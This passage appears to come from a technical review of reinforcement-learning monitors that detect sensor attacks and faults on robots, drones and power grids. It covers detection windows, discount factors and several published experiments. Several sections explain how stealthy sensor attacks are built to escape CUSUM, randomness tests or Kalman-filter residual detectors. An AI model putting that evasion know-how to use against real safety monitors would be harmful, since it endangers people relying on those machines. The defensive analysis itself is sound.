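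Average detection delay leaves out missed attacks, so it can make the single-reading monitor look better than it is. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which follows the set-up of a robot monitor called Sentinel, uses such an average. If runs end five seconds after the attack begins, the single-reading monitor catches about 6 per cent of the small shifts, after 2.5 seconds on average. The 100-reading monitor catches more than 90 per cent but takes between three and four seconds.

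Averaging also helps much less when errors are correlated, as they are between successive scanner sweeps. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily as readings get further apart, averaging 100 readings divides the noise by about 2.4 instead of 10. The threshold then has to rise to about 1.5, and a full window catches the small shift less than 1 per cent of the time.

Even when readings are independent, false alarms from overlapping windows are correlated. Two consecutive averages share 99 of their 100 readings, so if noise pushes one above the threshold, the next is probably above it too. On average, one decision in 10,000 is still a false alarm, but the alarms come in bursts of roughly nine, more than an hour apart. If the first alarm stops the robot, each burst causes only one stop. The designer could therefore lower the threshold to about 0.30 and still stop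 the robot no more often than the single-reading monitor does. Misses also cluster. If each window has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an anomaly, two consecutive windows have less than a 99 per cent chance between them, because both contain almost the same noise.

### The randomness monitor

In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) used a 100-reading window on a simulated ground vehicle that supplied 20 readings a second. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to steer a vehicle off course has to disturb the readings consistently, so their monitor checks whether the residuals look random. A rank test sorts the residuals by size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones, which should be about equal. A runs test counts the stretches in which the residuals keep rising or keep falling, since too many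 or too few suggest a pattern.

Bonczek and colleagues compared these tests with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence, and with a simple limit on each reading. They tuned every detector to raise an alarm on about 5 per cent of normal decisions, then attacked the speed sensor. An attack that gave the residuals a steady bias and less noise than usual raised the rank test's alarm rate from 4 to 99.8 per cent. Another, which imposed a repeating pattern of rises and falls, raised the runs test's alarm rate from 5 to 100 per cent. Neither attack pushed CUSUM or the simple limit above the 5 per cent target.

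Bonczek and colleagues chose the attacks to escape the other detectors, so these results do not show that randomness tests are better in general. Each randomness test also missed the attack that the other one caught, and in a further simulation, CUSUM detected an attack that passed both tests. The tests are useful as an addition to a detector that checks the size of the residuals, as Bonczek and colleagues propose.

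At 20 decisions a second, a 5 per cent false alarm rate means one false alarm every second, so a single alarm is not enough reason to stop the vehicle. The monitor calculates the alarm rate over another window and declares the sensor compromised if the rate is too high. In the simulation this window was also 100 steps long, so the decision about the sensor depended on about ten seconds of readings, twice the length of the window in each test. Some monitors for drones and rovers use longer windows, of 15 to 18.5 seconds.

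Bonczek and colleagues write that longer windows react more slowly than short ones but can detect better-hidden attacks. This is their only direct comparison of window lengths. They give no figures for a short window, so the simulation doesn't show how large either effect is.

Their formula for the rank test allows a partial comparison of window lengths. It applies to an attacker who knows the monitor and pushes some residuals as far as the simple limit allows, while keeping the others near zero with the opposite sign. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the attacker can push 12 of the 25 residuals (48 per cent) in a window of 25 readings, and 37 per cent in a window of 100. The share approaches 29 per cent as the window grows, so each further extension adds less constraint. Very short windows also suit these tests poorly, because the formulas that set their thresholds assume at least 20 readings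 for the rank test and 25 for the runs test.

Bonczek and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real vehicle moving at 0.15 metres per second, with false readings from its heading sensor. Under both kinds of attack, the vehicle entered a restricted area marked with tape. The simple limit did not react, but the alarm rate of the relevant randomness test rose. They report no detection delays for this trial, so it is unclear whether the alarm would have come early enough to keep the vehicle out.

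### The discount factor as look-ahead

The weights that a discount factor γ gives to all future steps add up to 1/(1−γ), which engineers use as a rule of thumb for the look-ahead horizon in steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an experimental engine, gives the example of γ = 0.99, for which the horizon is about 100 steps. That is five seconds at 20 decisions a second, but only 2.5 seconds at 40. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same conversion to a program that plays a video game. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, and a γ of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about 180 seconds.

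Discounting gradually reduces the weight of rewards as they get further away. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, but one 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004 per cent, as *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) points out. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that a learner that discounts future rewards assigns the same values as one that does not discount but expects the run to end at random, with a 1 per cent chance at every step when γ = 0.99.

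If the look-ahead horizon is too short, a monitor may let a slow attack continue even when its observations are sufficient to detect it. Suppose the penalty for stopping is 25 points, as in the earlier Q-learning example, and an attack does 0.2 points of damage at every step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted damage from continuing forever is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than the penalty, so the monitor never stops. After one minute at 20 steps a second, the attack has done 240 points of damage. With γ = 0.995, the discounted damage is 40, so the monitor stops at once.

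*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives other small examples in which changing γ alone changes the best action. In one, a path gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50 points. Its total discounted reward is 12.5 points at γ = 0.5 but only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, because the higher γ gives the final loss almost its full weight.

The look-ahead horizon mainly has to cover the time between the last useful chance to stop and the harm. If a car can brake within a second, its monitor can safely ignore a crash that is a minute away, because there will be many later chances to stop. In some tasks, the last useful chance comes early. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for learned robot policies, found that a monitor based on the number of steps since the robot last made progress raised its alarms late relative to the last point at which the run was recoverable. A longer look-ahead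 alone would not fix this, because the monitor has to wait for evidence to accumulate.

### Why distant consequences are hard to learn

A longer look-ahead horizon makes it harder to work out which earlier decisions led to a later reward or penalty, a problem called credit assignment. If a crash comes 100 steps after the best moment to stop, the learner has to find that moment among 100 decisions to continue. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* notes that shorter time steps have the same effect, because they fit more decisions into the same physical time. Doubling a monitor's decision rate might help it catch a sudden attack, but it also doubles the number of decisions the learner has to sort out.

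In Q-learning, estimation errors can also spread backward along with the penalties. Suppose each update overestimates the value of "continue" by 0.1 points. The total error can then reach 0.1/(1−γ), which is 1 point for γ = 0.9 and 10 points for γ = 0.99. In the earlier example, "continue" was worth −29 and "stop" −25. With an error of 1 point, the monitor would still choose "stop", but with an error of 10 it would let the robot drive on.

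*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that errors do accumulate this way in practice. It compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate. The ordinary version made large errors in its values over long horizons, and bigger networks or lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, warn that early states can have badly wrong values even when the training error is small. A low training error therefore doesn't show that a monitor values early warnings correctly.

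Using several actual rewards at a time shortens the chain of estimates, but Xu and colleagues point out that this adds bias if the recorded decisions were poor. For a monitor, a recording in which the car drove on into a wall makes "continue" look bad many steps before the crash, even though a good monitor could have continued for a while and then stopped. Training on such recordings could cause unnecessary early stops. Xu and colleagues propose a method that balances the two kinds of update automatically. It did better than earlier methods on long benchmark tasks, but those tasks did not involve monitoring.

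A shorter look-ahead horizon can give better results even when distant consequences matter. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* trained programs on three tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps and scored them without discounting. Lower discount factors still improved the final scores on all three. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best horizon for planning with a learned model grows with the amount of data. In the video-game experiment, longer horizons improved performance up to the longest ones tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but these gains came from further training a program that was already skilled. A designer with a few hundred recorded attacks is probably closer to the case with little data, so a moderate discount factor is worth testing before a very high one.

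### Combining fast and slow detection

A designer who expects both sudden and slow attacks can run several windows in parallel, such as the latest reading alongside the 100-reading average, but this increases false alarms. If each of ten detectors has a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, together they can raise a false alarm on as many as one decision in 1,000, or one every 50 seconds at 20 decisions a second. To keep the total at one in 10,000, each detector needs a lower false-alarm rate, which requires a higher threshold. The table continues the illustrative calculation. Thresholds are in standard deviations of each detector's own noise, and the last column applies both to a single reading with a shift of 5 and to a full 100-reading window with a shift of 0.5.

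| Detectors | False-alarm rate allowed for each | Threshold | Chance of catching the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 3.89 | 87% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 77% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 60% |

Using two detectors lowers performance by about three percentage points on each shift, but removes the worst weakness of both windows. Adding dozens more is harder to justify. The calculation somewhat overstates the loss, because detectors that share readings often raise false alarms together, so a designer could use simulation to find slightly lower thresholds.

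Cumulative statistics don't require a fixed window. A CUSUM total designed for the shift of 0.5 and averaging at least 10,000 readings between false alarms would catch the large shift in about 0.2 seconds and the small one in about 3.7 seconds. The designer still has to assume which way the attack moves the residual.

*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) develops a cumulative version of the randomness monitor. At each step, the monitor checks whether a combined measure of the residuals is above or below its normal median. It keeps a running count in each direction and raises an alarm when either count reaches 2. Even in normal operation, each count triggers an alarm on about one reading in six, so the monitor tracks the alarm rate and reacts only if that rate leaves its normal range. It doesn't need to store a window of past results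 to estimate the rate. Each new result moves the estimate 1 per cent of the way towards that result, so a result k steps old has 0.99ᵏ times the weight of the newest, just as a discount factor of 0.99 weights a reward k steps in the future.

On a simulated vehicle with 100 readings a second, the detector reacted to both a constant attack and an alternating one, while CUSUM's alarm rate did not reveal either. As in the earlier paper, the attacks were designed to escape CUSUM. Bonczek and Bezzo recommend using both detectors together, since one that counts only the signs of errors ignores their size. An attacker could escape it by keeping the signs random while making large changes to the readings.

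A neural network with memory can instead learn which parts of the past to keep. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested memory separately from credit assignment. They compared an LSTM, which carries a summary from step to step, with a Transformer, which can access the stored history directly. In one maze, the program saw the goal's location at the start and had to remember it until reaching a junction. Every wrong step brought an immediate penalty, so the task required a long memory but almost no look-ahead. The LSTM began to fail when it had to remember the location for 250 steps, while the Transformer succeeded at 1,500. At 20 readings a second, these are 12.5 and 75 seconds.

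Ni and colleagues then moved the clue one step behind the starting point. The program had to step away from the goal to find the clue, and it received the reward for that decision only at the end of the run. Both networks failed when the reward was 250 steps away, although the Transformer had ample memory for the task. Deeper Transformers helped at around 100 steps but not at the longer distances. Better memory therefore does not solve the credit-assignment problem. The maze also tested memory of a clear fact seen once, which may be much easier than recognising a small drift spread over hundreds of noisy readings. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of memory length does not account for noise.

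Another option is to train separate fast and slow monitors, each with its own evidence window and discount factor. The fast monitor could stop the car, while the slow one could alert an operator to check a sensor. The slow monitor's false alarms would then be less disruptive, so it could use a lower threshold. Running both is unlikely to require too much computing power. In 2011, Modayil and colleagues updated 2,160 predictions in 55 milliseconds on a laptop, with discount factors of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 for horizons of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. Their system did not raise alarms, but a monitor could compare such predictions with later readings, though it would have to wait several seconds to fully check an eight-second prediction.

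A learned rule can also use fast and slow evidence together instead of applying a separate threshold to each. In one simulated run by Cooper and Meyn, separate thresholds of about 8 and 6 on two CUSUM totals caused a false alarm, which a rule learned by Q-learning for the pair of totals avoided. A single run is weak evidence, and neither total was designed specifically for slow attacks. For a robot, the training runs would also have to include enough slow attacks.

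## Experiments in simulation and on recorded data

Early studies of monitors trained by reinforcement learning mostly used simulated machines or recordings. A simulator lets a designer repeat an attack ten thousand times and know exactly when each one began, so these studies can measure error rates that would take months to measure on a robot. The first example is a detector that protects a power grid, but like a robot monitor, it must choose whether to continue or stop.

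### The power-grid detector

In *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* (2018), Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues described what they believed was the first use of reinforcement learning to detect attacks on an electricity grid as they happen. Their simulated grid had 14 connection points and 23 meters. A Kalman filter used the meter readings to estimate the grid's electrical state, and an attacker could corrupt the readings from an unknown step onward.

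At each step, the filter predicts the grid's state from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction using the new readings. The detector adds up the squared differences that remain:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{k=1}^{23}\left(y_{k,t}-\hat y_{k,t}\right)^2$$

Here y is the reading from meter k, and ŷ is the reading that the corrected estimate implies. Each meter has a noise variance of 0.0002, so in normal operation η averages at most 23 × 0.0002 = 0.0046.

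The detector then reduces η to one of four levels, with boundaries at 0.0095, 0.0105 and 0.0115. Kurt and colleagues chose these values by watching η during simulated normal operation. The lowest boundary is about twice the highest possible normal average, so nearly all normal readings fall in level 1.

A single high reading may be noise, but several in a row suggest an attack, so the detector keeps a window of the last four levels. Each level has four possible values, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible windows, such as 1, 1, 3, 4. For each window, a table stores the expected cost of continuing and the expected cost of stopping. The trained detector consists of these 512 numbers, and at every step it looks up the current window and takes the action with the lower expected cost. The table grows quickly with longer windows or more levels. With five levels and a window of six, it would need 15,625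 rows, and the learner would have to visit each row often enough to estimate its costs.

The costs are those of the stopping-time problem, 1 for a false alarm and c for each step of delay. Kurt and colleagues trained one detector with c = 0.2, so that five steps of delay cost as much as a false alarm, and another with c = 0.02. They used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(o,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(o,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + Q_{\text{old}}(o',a')\bigr)$$

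In this formula, o is the current window, o′ is the next one, and r is the cost just incurred. Q-learning would use the cost of the best action in the next window, whereas SARSA uses the cost of a′, the action the learner chooses there. Suppose an attack is under way, c is 0.2, the table lists a cost of 0.5 for "continue", and the learner will choose "stop" in the next window, at a listed cost of 0.1. With α = 0.1, the new estimate for "continue" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.48.

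Training requires examples of attacks, but real attack data are scarce. Kurt and colleagues therefore simulated weak attacks, reasoning that a detector sensitive to these would also catch stronger ones. To avoid detection, an attacker would then have to make changes too small to do much damage. The simulated attacks added between 0.02 and 0.06 to every meter reading, and in half of the training runs they also added random noise.

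These attacks are weak only compared with what an attacker might do. Normal meter noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the attacks shift all 23 meters at once by 1.4 to 4.2 standard deviations. That is a much clearer signal than the half-standard-deviation shift in a single stream that Cooper and Meyn used.

### Results by attack type

With no attack, the detector trained at c = 0.2 ran for about 947,000 steps on average before raising a false alarm, and the one trained at c = 0.02 ran for about 7.9 million. On a car that makes 40 decisions a second, these averages would equal 6.6 and 55 hours.

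Kurt and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials for each of eight types of attack. They counted an attack as detected if the alarm came within 10 steps of its start, and as missed if it came later.

| Attack | Recall, c = 0.2 | Recall, c = 0.02 | Precision, c = 0.2 | Precision, c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured false data | 97.56% | 94.49% | 99.68% | 99.93% |
| Changed network (two lines fail) | 98.08% | 97.85% | 99.72% | 99.99% |
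| Six other types | 100% | 100% | 99.68–99.77% | 99.94–99.98% |

The six other types were random false data, added noise, noise correlated between meters, false data combined with noise, missing readings, and a changed network combined with false data and noise. The detector had trained on two of these, random false data and false data combined with noise.

Structured false data was the hardest to detect because the attacker changes all the readings consistently, so that together they match a different but possible state of the grid. The change is still visible at first, because the false state differs from the one the filter predicted. But the filter soon moves its estimate towards the false state, and η falls again. The more cautious detector missed more than twice as many of these attacks, probably because the evidence may disappear while it waits for more.

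The high precision depends on how often the simulator produced attacks. Attacks began after about 2,600 steps on average, which left little time for a false alarm. If they came once in a million steps, about half of the first alarms from the c = 0.2 detector would be false, and about 11 per cent of those from the c = 0.02 detector. The average time between false alarms is therefore a more useful measure for an operator, because it does not depend on how often attacks occur.

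Kurt and colleagues compared their learned detector with two others that judge each step separately. The Euclidean detector measures the distance between the actual and predicted readings, and the cosine detector measures how closely their patterns match. For almost every type of attack, the learned detector had a shorter average delay at the same probability of a false alarm. When readings were missing, all three detectors reacted almost immediately. The paper does not list the other two detectors' error rates by attack type, so the size of the learned detector's advantage is harder to assess than its own results.

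The learned detector had a memory of four readings and its competitors had none, which could account for much of its lead. Kurt and colleagues attribute the result to the detector's ability to distinguish brief noise from a persistent attack. A simple rule such as "stop when two of the last four readings are above level 1" would do the same without reinforcement learning. They tested neither such a rule nor CUSUM, which they considered unsuitable because it requires a model of the attack. But their training also required simulated attacks, and an engineer could have used the same simulations to tune a CUSUM detector.

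Cooper and Meyn later found a weakness in tables of this kind. They first divided their CUSUM total into bins and learned a separate value for each. The stopping threshold depended partly on the spacing of the bins, and it wasn't close to optimal at every false-alarm penalty. Replacing the bins with a few smooth functions gave better decisions after less training. Kurt and colleagues divided the residual rather than a cumulative total, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is a reason to check whether different boundaries would change their detector much.

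### The drone with a parachute

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a monitor for a simulated six-rotor drone. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone along a planned route inside a box-shaped region of airspace. The monitor could either let the autopilot continue or cut the rotors and open a parachute. The danger came from random wind rather than attacks. Without a monitor, the wind pushed the drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights.

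The reward was 0 while the drone stayed inside the box, −α for opening the parachute and −1 for leaving the box. Suppose the monitor has one last chance to open the parachute, which is certain to work. The expected penalty for continuing is p, the probability of leaving the box, so the monitor should open the parachute if p is greater than α. With α = 0.2, the threshold is a 20 per cent risk. Earlier in the flight the threshold could be higher, because the monitor would have more chances to act.

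The simulator used more than 250 variables, but the monitor received only nine features: the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind speed in two, and whether the parachute was open. The monitor estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of these features. Lazarus and colleagues avoided a neural network because they wanted a switching rule that engineers could inspect and verify.

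The weighted sum is too simple to capture the angle between the drone's velocity and the nearest edge, although Lazarus and colleagues expected it to do so. Eastward speed makes the same contribution to the sum whether the nearest edge is to the east or to the west. Adding a feature that multiplies speed by direction would solve this and still leave a rule that people could read.

### Exploring when "stop" is irreversible

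A reinforcement learner explores by occasionally picking an action at random. If this monitor randomly picks "deploy" even once, the parachute stays open until the drone lands, so the learner gets no data on what would have happened if the flight had continued.

Even rare random choices make a random deployment likely over a long flight. If the learner picks a random action on 1 per cent of steps, and half of those actions are "deploy", the chance of no random deployments in 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For half of the flights to have none, the learner would have to choose randomly on only about 0.14 per cent of steps.

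In the first training runs by Lazarus and colleagues, the parachute opened on every flight. Changing the rate of random actions didn't help, and they concluded that the random starting weights were probably the cause. If those weights happen to give "deploy" a higher score than "continue", the monitor opens the parachute even when it isn't taking a random action. It then never completes a flight, so it has little chance to learn that continuing is often harmless.

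As a check, the researchers adjusted the weights by hand to discourage opening the parachute, and the drone began to complete its flights. But they had no principled way to choose the size of the adjustment, so they recorded flights in which a simple baseline opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge. They fitted the initial weights to these recordings and then continued with ordinary Q-learning. The recordings contained both completed flights and parachute deployments, so the initial weights reflected both outcomes.

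This repair may also limit what the monitor learns. The baseline opens the parachute only near the edge, so its recordings contain no examples of deployment in the middle of the box, even when a strong wind makes an exit likely. The monitor can learn the value of such deployments only later, through the same random exploration that caused the problem.

The power-grid detector had a similar problem. During training, the learner took the action it rated worse on 10 per cent of steps. In the first 400,000 training runs, the attack began at step 100. If the detector stopped only at random before the attack, only about 12 of those runs would have reached it. Kurt and colleagues therefore added another 400,000 runs in which the attack began at the first step. SARSA also includes the penalties for the learner's random stops in its estimates, so continuing looks worse during training than it would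 be for the finished detector, which never stops at random.

Cooper and Meyn explored differently in their 2024 experiments, drawing a random threshold at the start of each run from a range around the theoretical estimate of the best one. When exploring, the learner stopped only if the CUSUM total had reached that threshold. Whether a run lasted long enough to include the attack therefore depended on the evidence rather than on hundreds of separate random choices. A drone monitor could explore similarly by drawing a random distance from the edge before each flight.

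Another solution in a simulator is to save the state before each deployment and run the flight twice, once with the parachute and once without, so that the designer knows the result of both actions. A physical drone can't fly through the same gust of wind twice, so training on one would require either many unnecessary parachute landings or a good starting policy.

### The operating curve

To compare the learned monitor with the fixed-distance baseline, Lazarus and colleagues plotted the share of flights that stayed inside the box against the share on which the parachute opened. Each point represents one value of α for the learned monitor or one distance for the baseline. Points closer to the upper left corner are better because they represent fewer exits and fewer deployments.

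Without a monitor, the parachute never opens and about 75 per cent of flights stay inside the box. If the parachute always works, an ideal monitor would open it on the other 25 per cent, and every flight would stay inside. A monitor that opened it on a randomly chosen half of flights, early enough to help, would keep 87.5 per cent inside. The height of a monitor's curve above the results of random choice therefore indicates how well it selects the dangerous flights.

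Under the same simulated winds, the learned monitor's curve was consistently better than the baseline's. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single setting, because a monitor can reduce exits simply by opening the parachute more often. But the baseline used only distance to the edge, so it treated a drone hovering two metres away the same as one at that distance flying towards the edge at 10 metres per second. The second drone is in more danger. A rule based on the time until the drone reaches the edge, or a classifier trained on the same nine features, would have been a fairer baseline.

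The test also used one short route with four waypoints. It showed that the monitor could handle new winds of the kind it had trained on, but not whether its weights would work for a different route or a drone carrying a heavier load.

### Switching controllers in the air

A less drastic monitor can hand control to a backup and later return it. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) studied simulated vehicles that follow a leader without hitting it. An untrusted controller follows the leader more aggressively than a safety controller does. At each step, the monitor chooses between them, aiming to use the untrusted controller as much as possible without a collision.

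The usual approach is reachability analysis. The monitor calculates every state the vehicle could reach under the untrusted controller within a fixed time, and switches to the safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This can fail because the safety controller may already be unable to prevent a collision by then. Suppose a car is travelling at 4 metres per second, needs 2 metres to stop, and is 1.9 metres from a wall. It will travel 1.6 metres in the next 0.4 seconds, so a monitor that checks only those 0.4 seconds predicts no collision and lets the car continue, even though it is already too close to the wall to stop in time.

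The monitor can guarantee safety by keeping the vehicle within its recoverable set, the states from which the safety controller can avoid harm indefinitely. This method requires an accurate model and can be too cautious. It never lets the vehicle enter some states that may be dangerous under the safety controller but harmless under the untrusted one, which would leave them on the next step.

Miller and colleagues looked for a guarantee in the reward itself. The monitor earns up to r_max for each step on which it uses the untrusted controller, and receives the following reward in an unsafe state:

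$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

Here γ is the discount factor and n is the number of possible states. The monitor's discounted rewards can total at most r_max/(1−γ). In a deterministic system, a fixed rule that depends only on the current state reaches an unsafe state within n steps or never, because by then it must have repeated a state and entered a loop. Dividing by γⁿ makes the penalty large enough to outweigh all possible rewards even after discounting. Every unsafe rule therefore has a negative total, and since safe rules earn at least zero, the best rule must be safe if a safe rule exists. The proof extends to systems with random transitions, but the penalty has to be larger.

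The full penalty is impractical for a realistic machine because, with γ = 0.995 and a million states, it would have more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of a training run, which was 150 steps for cars in a line and 400 for the other tasks. For a maximum reward of 1, this gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485. The argument then covers only collisions within the length of a run.

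The theorem also describes the best possible rule, but a trained neural network may fall short of it. Miller and colleagues evaluated each network after every round of training and kept the best performer among those with no collisions. They then tested it in 100 randomised runs of each task. Neither the learned monitors nor the reachability monitor caused a collision, but zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

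The table gives the average share of time on the untrusted controller in these runs. The decision times come from separate tests on an ordinary quad-core processor.

| Task | Untrusted controller used, learned monitor | Untrusted controller used, reachability | Time per decision, learned monitor | Time per decision, reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a line | 65.3% | 19.5% | about 4 ms | 5–11 ms |
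| Vehicles that turn | 56.6% | 7.4% | 3–4 ms | 38–40 ms |
| Same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% | 3–4 ms | 92–97 ms |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% | 3–4 ms | 178–193 ms |
| Group of four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% | 6 ms | 876 ms |

Reinforcement learning reduced needless switching by a wide margin in three of the five tasks. In the other two, reachability analysis allowed more use of the untrusted controller, and Miller and colleagues concluded that their training had found safe but not optimal rules. The learned monitor was much faster than reachability analysis on the complicated tasks. It could run on that processor in a small car that receives a new laser scan every 25 milliseconds, while reachability analysis would be too slow for every task except the first.

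More use of the untrusted controller can also reduce the safety margin. In the separate tests with turning vehicles, the time to collision fell to between 86 and 104 milliseconds with the learned monitor, compared with 153 to 179 with reachability. When the obstacle was added, the margin was larger with the learned monitor.

The reachability monitor was not a perfectly safe reference either. For most tasks, Miller and colleagues could not compute the recoverable set, so they used the weaker rule that only looks ahead for a fixed time. They also report a safety violation under reachability in one of the separate tests with cars in a line. This is surprising because it was the one task for which they had the recoverable set, which should have prevented a violation if the car started inside it.

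*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) casts doubt on whether a monitor should override a learned controller. It compared two ways of protecting small drones when satellite navigation becomes unreliable, neither of which used a monitor trained by reinforcement learning. One used a worst-case estimate to restrict the drones' actions whenever a barrier condition required it, and gave no measurable safety benefit. The other used the same estimate to give the learned controller corrected, worst-case observations, and reduced near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent. The study attributes the difference to the controller's learned ability to resolve a conflict over several steps, which the single-step restriction disrupted. A monitor that can only choose between controllers may therefore miss a better response, at least when the controller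 is sound but its sensor data are unreliable.

### Recorded data from a robot arm

In *Anomaly Detection in UR5 Robots Using Reinforcement Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2025), Messaoudi, Duran and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to recordings from a real UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The data came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each record contained 92 values, including joint positions, speeds, electrical currents and the differences between actual and intended motion.

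The researchers trained four deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the value of each action. One was trained to detect any anomaly, and the other three to detect anomalies in position, velocity or current. Each network labelled a record normal or anomalous and received a reward of +1 if the label was right and −1 if it was wrong.

The abstract reports an accuracy of up to 93.2 per cent and a best F1 score of 0.89, but they come from different networks. The F1 score is for position anomalies, where accuracy was 90.6 per cent, and it averages the scores for normal and anomalous records. The accuracy of 93.2 per cent is for current anomalies, and Messaoudi and colleagues call it misleading. That network found only 53 per cent of the anomalies, and only 59 per cent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 8 per cent of the records were anomalous, so labelling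 every record normal would have given an accuracy of about 92 per cent.

For velocity anomalies, the paper gives complete counts from one operating condition:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous records | 990 | 394 |
| Normal records | 220 | 3,553 |

The network missed 28 per cent of the anomalies and raised a false alarm on 5.8 per cent of normal records. At 40 readings a second, that would be more than two false alarms a second. A monitor that stopped the arm at the first alarm would be unusable, although one that waited for several alarms in a row might work.

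The method by Messaoudi and colleagues needs labels for training, although they describe it as unsupervised, because the reward depends on whether each output is correct. The network's outputs also don't affect the order of the records, so the task is classification, as with the detector by Wu and Ortiz. With rewards of +1 and −1, the best rule is to report an anomaly only when one is more likely than not. That suits a dataset in which missed anomalies and false alarms are equally serious, but it makes the network more likely to miss rare anomalies.

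Each decision used only a single record and the time since the previous one. Messaoudi and colleagues suggest that this limited memory could make slowly developing faults hard to detect, and that velocity and current anomalies were harder to find because they are brief. They did not report results by anomaly duration or measure detection delay, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. They also did not compare the monitor with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels.

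### Simulated noise and unfamiliar attacks

Simulation is especially useful for measuring rare false alarms. On a car making 40 decisions a second, the more cautious power-grid detector would raise a false alarm about every 55 hours. An engineer would need about 100 false alarms to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent, which would take more than seven months of continuous driving. A simulator can collect them much faster and repeat the measurement for each value of c.

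But the result depends on the simulated noise, particularly when false alarms are rare. Suppose a simple detector compares each reading with a threshold and the noise is Gaussian. For false alarms to come every 947,000 steps on average, the threshold must be about 4.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the real sensor's noise is 20 per cent larger, the same threshold is 3.95 standard deviations, and a false alarm comes about every 26,000 steps. At 40 readings a second, the average time between false alarms falls from 6.6 hours to 11 minutes. The power-grid simulation assumed independent Gaussian noise with a known variance, whereas a robot's errors may change with its speed, its temperature or the surface under its wheels.

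An engineer can correct part of this problem by recording normal operation on the real robot and adjusting the threshold. Unfamiliar attacks are harder to prepare for, because no recording of normal operation contains them. Kurt and colleagues tested the detector on several types of attack absent from training, and it caught nearly all of them, but only because every one of those attacks raised η. If an attacker controlled all the meters, the sign-flipping attack studied by Gupta and colleagues would leave the distribution of η unchanged, so the detector could not detect it.

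The tests also provided little evidence about slow attacks. All eight types of attack began at full strength, and the detector had to react within 10 steps using a window of four. An attacker who increased the false data gradually could give the Kalman filter time to adjust, keeping each reading close to the filter's prediction. Training on small but sudden changes does not prepare a detector for this, because the filter may remove the evidence before it reaches the table.

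## A trial on a robot car: the RoboCop monitor

RoboCop ran on a physical car as well as in a simulator. Kaur and colleagues presented it at a robotics conference in October 2024 as a defence against zero-day attacks, which exploit weaknesses that defenders do not yet know about. RoboCop checks the car's control program before it runs, then uses a monitor trained by reinforcement learning to observe the car while it drives. The abstract reports 93 per cent accuracy on zero-day attacks, detection in under 7 seconds on the real car, and 12 per cent extra computation.

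The attacker knows the car's hardware and software well and gets malicious code onto the car. This code can attack the sensors, the controller or the actuators. In all the experiments, the car's task is to follow a wall or drive along a hallway.

### The software check

The check treats the control program as a sequence of bytes. A neural network turns each byte into a short list of numbers and passes the sequence through three parallel filters, which respond to patterns 3, 5 and 8 positions long. The network then outputs a point in what Kaur and colleagues call a latent feature space, where programs with similar code should lie close together.

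Training pulls each program towards the centre of its own class. To judge a new program, RoboCop measures its Mahalanobis distance from each centre. This measure normally allows for how widely a class is spread, so a difference of 3 units counts as 3 if the feature's standard deviation within the class is 1, but only as 1 if the standard deviation is 3. RoboCop assigns the program to a known class if its distance from the nearest centre is less than the smallest gap between any two known centres. For example, if the two closest centres are 6 units apart, a program 2 units from a centre is familiar and one 9 units from every centre is not.

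Unfamiliar code may be benign, because an honest programmer's new controller can also be far from every centre. A classifier therefore still has to label the program benign or malicious and give that label a probability. RoboCop runs benign programs and blocks malicious ones. If the probability is below another threshold, the online monitor checks how the car behaves.

Kaur and colleagues do not make clear whether the monitor also runs when the classifier is confident. Elsewhere they describe it as continuous protection against attacks that get past the first stage. If only uncertain programs activate it, a malicious program that the classifier confidently labels benign would run the car unmonitored.

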